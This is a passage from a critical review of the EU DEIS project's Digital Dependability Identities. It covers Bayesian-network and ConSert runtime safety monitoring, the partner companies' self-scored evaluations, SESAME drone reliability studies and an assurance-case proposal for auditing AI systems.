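A ConSert treats each condition as either true or false, although sensor data is rarely that certain. As part of DEIS, Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues addressed this limitation in *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (2019) by using a Bayesian network, a model that uses uncertain information to calculate how probable different situations are.

The example is again a follower in a two-vehicle platoon, which must keep a safe distance and obey the speed limit. Engineers define six possible states and an action for each. If both conditions hold, the follower continues. If it is too close or too fast, it slows down, and if it is speeding and dangerously close, it brakes to a stop. If it cannot verify the conditions, it switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which relies only on the vehicle's own equipment.

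The network combines information from both vehicles and the roadside. For example, it compares the distances the two vehicles measure, and it requests confirmation of the speed limit because a vehicle driving close behind another may miss a road sign.

Kabir and colleagues presented six test cases, one for each state, and the network identified every state correctly. In one case, the vehicles' distance measurements differed by 0.7 m, more than the permitted 0.5 m, and the speed limit was unconfirmed, so the network classified the conditions as unverifiable. The cases test the logic rather than realistic driving. They use a fixed safe distance of 5 m even at 48 miles per hour (about 21 m/s), where the earlier formula gave more than 20 m with the illustrative values.

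In another example, the inputs were probabilities. The network gave a 53% probability that both conditions held and a 26% probability that the vehicle could not verify them. Most of the remaining probability was assigned to speeding or driving too close. Kabir and colleagues chose the most probable state, so the vehicle would continue as before.

They call this rule simplistic, and its simplicity is a serious weakness. There was almost an even chance that the vehicle should have done something else, and an unnecessary switch to cruise control does far less harm than a collision. They suggest choosing the more safety-critical state when two are about equally likely, but that would not have changed the decision here. A better rule would also consider how much harm each mistake could cause.

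The Bayesian network does not solve the problem of unforeseen conditions either, because Kabir and colleagues assume that engineers can list every possible state during design. The researchers left the network's connection to DDIs and ConSerts for future work.

### Running the checks on small computers

A system has to repeat these checks throughout its operation without slowing down its normal work. In *Live in ConSerts*, Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021) presented software that turns a ConSert into a monitoring program written in Rust and intended for microcontrollers, computers close to the equipment, and the cloud. They tried it on a robot-assisted manufacturing task in FabOS, a German research project separate from DEIS.

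One generated guarantee is that the area further away from the robot is free of people. For this guarantee, the program requires that a safety engineer has approved the installation and that either the area is empty or any detected object is approaching at no more than 2 m/s. If the speed reading is missing, the program treats the speed condition as false, so a broken sensor cannot make the area appear safe.

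The monitor also takes a majority vote over recent readings. With a window of three, one wrong reading cannot change the result, but the monitor needs two readings to detect a real change. Engineers have to allow for this delay when they calculate the system's response time.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Evaluation Time* describes a benchmark on a board with a 64 MHz processor, 1 MB of flash storage and 256 kB of working memory. Safety-critical products do not use such boards, but they use chips with comparable speed and memory. The researchers measured how calculation time and program size change as a ConSert includes more runtime evidence. They joined all the evidence with an OR gate and set every piece to false, which forces the program to examine each one and gives the longest calculation.

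The programs are short enough for people to review. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Verification and Validation*, they contain about 150 lines of fixed code plus about 10 for each element of the ConSert, so a ConSert with 20 elements would need about 350 lines. The developers could not yet validate the step that translates this code into the program the processor runs, so a review of the code could miss an error introduced there.

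The handbook describes exporting a ConSert as a DDI in the ODE format, but states that the developers had not fully integrated ConSerts into the DDI framework by 2022.

### The registry and the event-processing engine

In 2015, Schneider and colleagues proposed two further parts for the runtime side, the central registry of DDIs and an engine for complex event processing, which searches a stream of events for meaningful patterns as they happen. The DDIs would supply the rules, such as which failures lead to which effects, and the engine would use them to detect and diagnose problems. They were still evaluating this option at the time.

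In 2017, Armengaud and colleagues still planned to store DDI profiles in the cloud so that other companies could check them. DEIS does not appear to have built either the registry or the engine. In 2020, Reich and colleagues described the project's runtime work, naming ConSerts for comparing guarantees and Bayesian networks for monitoring, but they mentioned neither the registry nor the engine. Fraunhofer IESE's later software can check whether several ConSerts fit together, but users have to supply the files. A manufacturer testing a new product against machines already in the field would first have to obtain the ConSerts from those machines' makers.

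## Did DEIS show that the idea works, and what became of it?

When DEIS began in 2017, the project promised in its CORDIS description to develop methods and tools that would significantly reduce development time and cost of ownership. They would also help companies share dependability information along the supply chain and let systems check in the field whether they could safely work together. The description included no numerical targets for any of these aims.

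The partners tried DDIs on four products. Siemens used the European Train Control System, General Motors a system that monitors the driver's health, and Portable Medical Technology an app for cancer doctors. AVL had planned to use a driving simulator, which Armengaud and colleagues described in 2017 as a way to test functions such as an assistant that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic lights ahead. By the time of the evaluation, AVL had switched to truck platooning.

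*Evaluation of a Dependability Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), by Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues, reported the companies' assessments of all four products. Their 2020 paper, *Quality Improvement Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems*, repeated these results and added an assessment of DDIs in operation.

### The two health-related products

General Motors' system uses a camera and a sensor board inside the car to measure the health of the driver and passengers. If the driver's condition deteriorates, the software selects a response, such as notifying the emergency services or taking control of the car and parking it in a lay-by. The car also sends the measurements to an online service for further analysis.

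The measurements must reflect the driver's true condition despite noise in the signal, and the car must react quickly even when it has no network connection. The measurements are also private medical data. DEIS analysed three attacks on the system, which would trigger an emergency brake, make the car behave in unintended ways, or expose the driver's data. General Motors expected the DDI to help bring the system to market sooner. It also wanted the DDI to support security and privacy when the car communicates with other vehicles and the cloud.

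The cancer app, ONCOassist, does calculations that help doctors make treatment decisions. It already had European approval as a medical device. Portable Medical Technology wanted the app to read patient data directly from hospitals' electronic records, which would save time and avoid errors. However, hospitals buy their record systems from many vendors, so a connection that works everywhere is hard to build. An attack or a software fault could also corrupt the data and lead to a wrong calculation. The doctors' login details need protection too.

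In 2017, Armengaud and colleagues expected the app and a hospital's system to compare DDIs when they connected and exchange data only if the check succeeded. This would have tested cooperation between unfamiliar systems outside the vehicle industry. But in 2020, Regan and colleagues wrote that the app was not related to the runtime DDI, and did not explain the change. The company assessed only the design-time form.

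### How the companies scored the DDI

Each company chose a team of its own staff, who scored their product without the DDI and then with it. Siemens chose four safety and reliability specialists. The teams used formulas from three international standards on the quality of software and data (ISO 25022, 25023 and 25024) and agreed on the values through expert judgement. Each score is between 0 and 1.

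The standards contain 185 measures. People from the partner organisations, who also wrote the papers, selected 58 of them in five online meetings. They left out measures that a DDI does not affect, such as the appearance of the user interface, and considered how much work each measure would take. One measure they found suitable is the share of data items needing an accuracy check that engineers have checked. This selection is reasonable, but it means the averages cover only aspects that the partners thought a DDI might improve.

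The following table shows how much some of the design-time scores changed with the DDI. One point is 0.01 on the scale, so General Motors' rise in effectiveness from 0.39 to 0.56 counts as 17 points:

| Characteristic | General Motors | AVL | Portable Medical Technology | Siemens | Reported average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | +17 | +13 | +8 | +19 | 14.2 |
| Efficiency | +18 | +19 | +29 | +90 | 39.0 |
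| Reduction of economic risk | +12 | +20 | +35 | +14 | 20.3 |
| Reliability | +6 | +12 | +4 | −12 | 7.0 |
| Security | +8 | +20 | +18 | +20 | 16.5 |
| Traceability of data | +14 | +12 | +56 | +25 | 26.8 |

Regan and colleagues present the averages as percentages, but they are points on the scale. The 39.0 for efficiency means that the average score rose by 0.39 points, not that engineers worked 39% faster.

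More than half of that increase comes from Siemens, whose score rose from 0.05 to 0.95. Siemens explained that it was "expecting a significant increase" in what its engineers could do in the same time and a significant decrease in cost, so the largest improvement in the design-time evaluation is partly a forecast. The other three companies' efficiency scores rose by 22 points on average.

The published average improvement for reliability does not match the individual scores, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Siemens' score falls from 0.75 to 0.63, which neither paper explains. If that fall is correct, the average improvement is 2.5 points, not the published 7.0.

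The improvement in traceability is the easiest to believe, because ODE was designed to link claims to their evidence and all four companies reported a gain. The security scores are harder to interpret, because AVL and Siemens attributed their improvement to authentication rules, which a company can introduce without a DDI. General Motors reported no improvement in the confidentiality of its data, although it said a DDI can help engineers choose the best security solution.

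The companies also differed greatly in how much they gained. Across the ten characteristics of data quality, the average improvement was about 34 points for Portable Medical Technology, 24 for AVL, 8 for General Motors and 4 for Siemens. Siemens gave itself full marks on four of the ten even without the DDI, because train control equipment already has to meet strict safety standards. DDIs may be more useful to companies with less established procedures, but some teams may also just have scored more generously.

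Only General Motors and AVL assessed the DDI in operation. The overall averages were:

| Group of characteristics | Design time, four products | Runtime, two products |
|---|---|---|
| Quality for the user | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| Quality of the system and software | 10.9 | 17.4 |
| Quality of the data | 17.5 | 26.8 |

AVL reported the largest improvements at runtime. Its reliability score rose from 0.43 to 0.99, and its data consistency score rose from 0.30 to 1.00. AVL said failures had become less frequent, while notifications took slightly longer. The paper does not give the number of failures or how long AVL observed the system. For General Motors, 11 of the 21 scores with the runtime DDI are identical to those with the design-time DDI, so they add little new information.

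### Estimates rather than measured savings

Neither paper reports how many hours the engineers worked, how much money the companies spent, or how many mistakes they found with and without a DDI. Regan and colleagues conclude that both companies could complete all tasks in less time with runtime DDIs, but they do not describe the tasks or give any times. The 2019 paper announces an example of how one company calculated a score, but the example is missing.

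The papers also contain nothing about what engineers found difficult about using DDIs. This is a serious omission, because DEIS itself considered the format complex. The companies did name some areas where the DDI made no difference. Siemens, for instance, said it would not help move the train control system to a different environment or make the meaning of the data easier to understand.

The teams worked for companies that received EU money to develop and test DDIs, and they knew which scores were for their product with the DDI. They compared the DDI only with their own previous practice, so any careful use of safety models might have produced some of the improvement. The results are reasonable evidence that engineers in four companies thought DDIs were useful, but not of how much time or money a company would save.

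DEIS's final summary on CORDIS contains no figures for savings either. The project reported that it had reached all its milestones, despite some late deliverables, and had produced 35 peer-reviewed papers. After reviewers' recommendations, the partners also compiled 20 "tangible outcomes", which are one-page success stories that explain what users need, what DEIS contributed, and how the partners plan to exploit the result.

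The summary calls exploitation "very challenging", partly because DDIs are a set of complementary methods and tools, which is harder to sell than a single product, and partly because the project had to develop a general technology while applying it in four industrial cases. The partners decided to publish the core technology openly and to exploit the industrial results more privately.

### Drones that estimate their own risk of failure

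Much of the later research on DDIs concerns robots. From 2021 to 2023, the EU funded SESAME, a project on teams of robots that work together. According to *SESAME project*, a page by the Cypriot research centre KIOS, the project had 17 partners, The Open Group coordinated it, and the University of York led its technical direction. CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems* lists executable DDIs as one of the project's two key technologies.

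An executable DDI combines the safety models from development with software that monitors the robot and diagnoses problems. It can calculate how likely a failure is and update the result as new sensor data arrives, whereas a ConSert only determines whether fixed conditions are true.

With SESAME funding, Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues (2022), in *SafeDrones*, built an early prototype for drones. It uses a fault tree in which the battery, the processor and the propulsion system each have their own model. The battery model has four charge levels, and the propulsion model takes into account which motors still work. For the processor, the software uses the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat shortens the life of electronics:

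L = M / e^[(E/k)(1/R − 1/T)]

L is the average time to failure at the current temperature T, and M is the average at a reference temperature R. Both temperatures are in kelvin. E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat affects the part, and k is the Boltzmann constant. Aslansefat and colleagues used 1,000 hours at 29 °C for M and 0.3 electronvolts for E. With these values, a processor at 60 °C would last about 340 hours on average.

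The test used a four-motor drone that looks for electricity poles from a height of about 50 metres. A normal mission took 750 seconds, and the estimated probability of failure stayed below the limit of 0.9 throughout. In a mission with two simulated faults, the battery level dropped from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds, and the processor began to overheat after 400 seconds. The estimate passed 0.9 at 500 seconds, which triggered an emergency landing.

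The experiment shows that the software can combine several faults and respond to them during a flight. It does not show that the estimates are accurate, because Aslansefat and colleagues did not compare them with how often such drones actually fail. They also assumed that the monitoring system never makes a mistake. The limit of 0.9 is very high for a drone that might fly over people, since the drone would continue even if its software estimated an 85% chance of failure. Aslansefat and colleagues note that safety experts should set the limit.

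### Search and rescue with machine learning

*Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to three drones that search for people after a disaster. The team tested the system in simulations and in the field. ConSerts combine the monitors' results to determine whether each drone should continue, wait, return or land immediately. A further check determines whether the remaining drones can take over the tasks of a drone that cannot continue.

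In one test, a drone's battery again dropped from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the SESAME software, the drone returned immediately for a new battery, which took an estimated 60 seconds. With the software, it continued until the probability of failure reached 0.9 at about 510 seconds, by which time it had finished the mission. Availability was about 91% with the software and 80% without it.

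Nikolaou and colleagues present this as an improvement in safety, but availability and safety are different properties. The drone achieved higher availability by flying for more than four minutes with a faulty battery, and returning immediately might well have been safer.

The drones use machine learning to recognise people in camera images. Even when the camera and computer work perfectly, the software may miss a person because the scene looks different from its training images. A traditional fault tree does not cover this kind of failure. One monitor, SafeML, measures how much recent images differ from the training images. Another, DeepKnowledge, examines the activity inside the neural network. A Bayesian network then estimates how serious it would be to miss someone and whether the drone should search the area again.

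At a high altitude, the monitors reported an uncertainty above 90%, so the drone flew lower. The uncertainty fell to about 75%, and the accuracy of the search rose to 99.8%. The paper does not give the accuracy at the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The uncertainty value is also probably not the probability of a mistake, since it was still about 75% when the search was 99.8% accurate. Engineers would need to run tests to find out which values are dangerous.

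Nikolaou and colleagues also sent false messages to a drone to make it leave its planned path. The security part of the executable DDI, which compares network alerts with an attack tree, detected the attack immediately. Another drone then used its camera to help locate the affected drone and guide it to a safe landing without satellite positioning. The test usefully demonstrates safety and security models working together, but the paper describes only one such attack and does not report how often the system raises false alarms.

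SESAME also carried out evaluations with industrial users. CORDIS reports "significant improvements for robotics engineers" and important business benefits, but again gives no figures.

### A proposal for auditing AI

DDIs also appeared in a proposal for approving machines that use AI. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Rasmus Adler and Michael Klaes of Fraunhofer IESE presented results from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. They argued that existing safety standards do not suit machine learning. For the strictest integrity level in IEC 61508, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. According to Adler and Klaes, common image classifiers and similar models make a mistake once in every 10 to 1,000 uses.

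They proposed that manufacturers instead present an assurance case for each system. The manufacturer would first argue that conventional software could hardly do the job and that other parts of the machine limit the harm from a wrong output. It would then have to show that it had reduced the model's failure probability as far as reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability met a target.

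Adler and Klaes presented the DDI as a concrete way to build such a case from suppliers' contributions. For example, a supplier might guarantee that an infrared camera detects workers, provided their body heat is visible through their clothes. The company that operates the machine would then have to restrict what workers wear. A DDI would record this condition and the analysis behind it.

At a workshop, experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies raised several difficulties. Two auditors might reach different conclusions about the same assurance case. Suppliers may want to keep secret the details that others need to find weaknesses in the argument. Few people know enough about both safety and machine learning to write or review an assurance case, and a checklist can be faster and cheaper. Adler and Klaes recommended trial projects and support for standardisation to address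 these problems. Their proposal left out DDIs that systems evaluate in operation, because many solutions in that field were still "in their infancy".

### Signs of adoption

Some work on DDIs continues. *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* presented the format again in 2023, and the online documentation of SafeDrones now covers drones with four, six or eight motors as well as electric aircraft that take off vertically. MathWorks lists only 135 downloads for related code on drone reliability, and a download does not show that anyone used the code in a product.

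Most of this work still involves institutions that developed the DDI. Hull and Fraunhofer IESE took part in both drone studies, and York led SESAME's technical work. No commercial product is known to carry a DDI, and no regulator or safety standard is known to require one. Companies may still use DDIs internally without announcing it, especially since DEIS planned to keep much of the industrial use of its results private.
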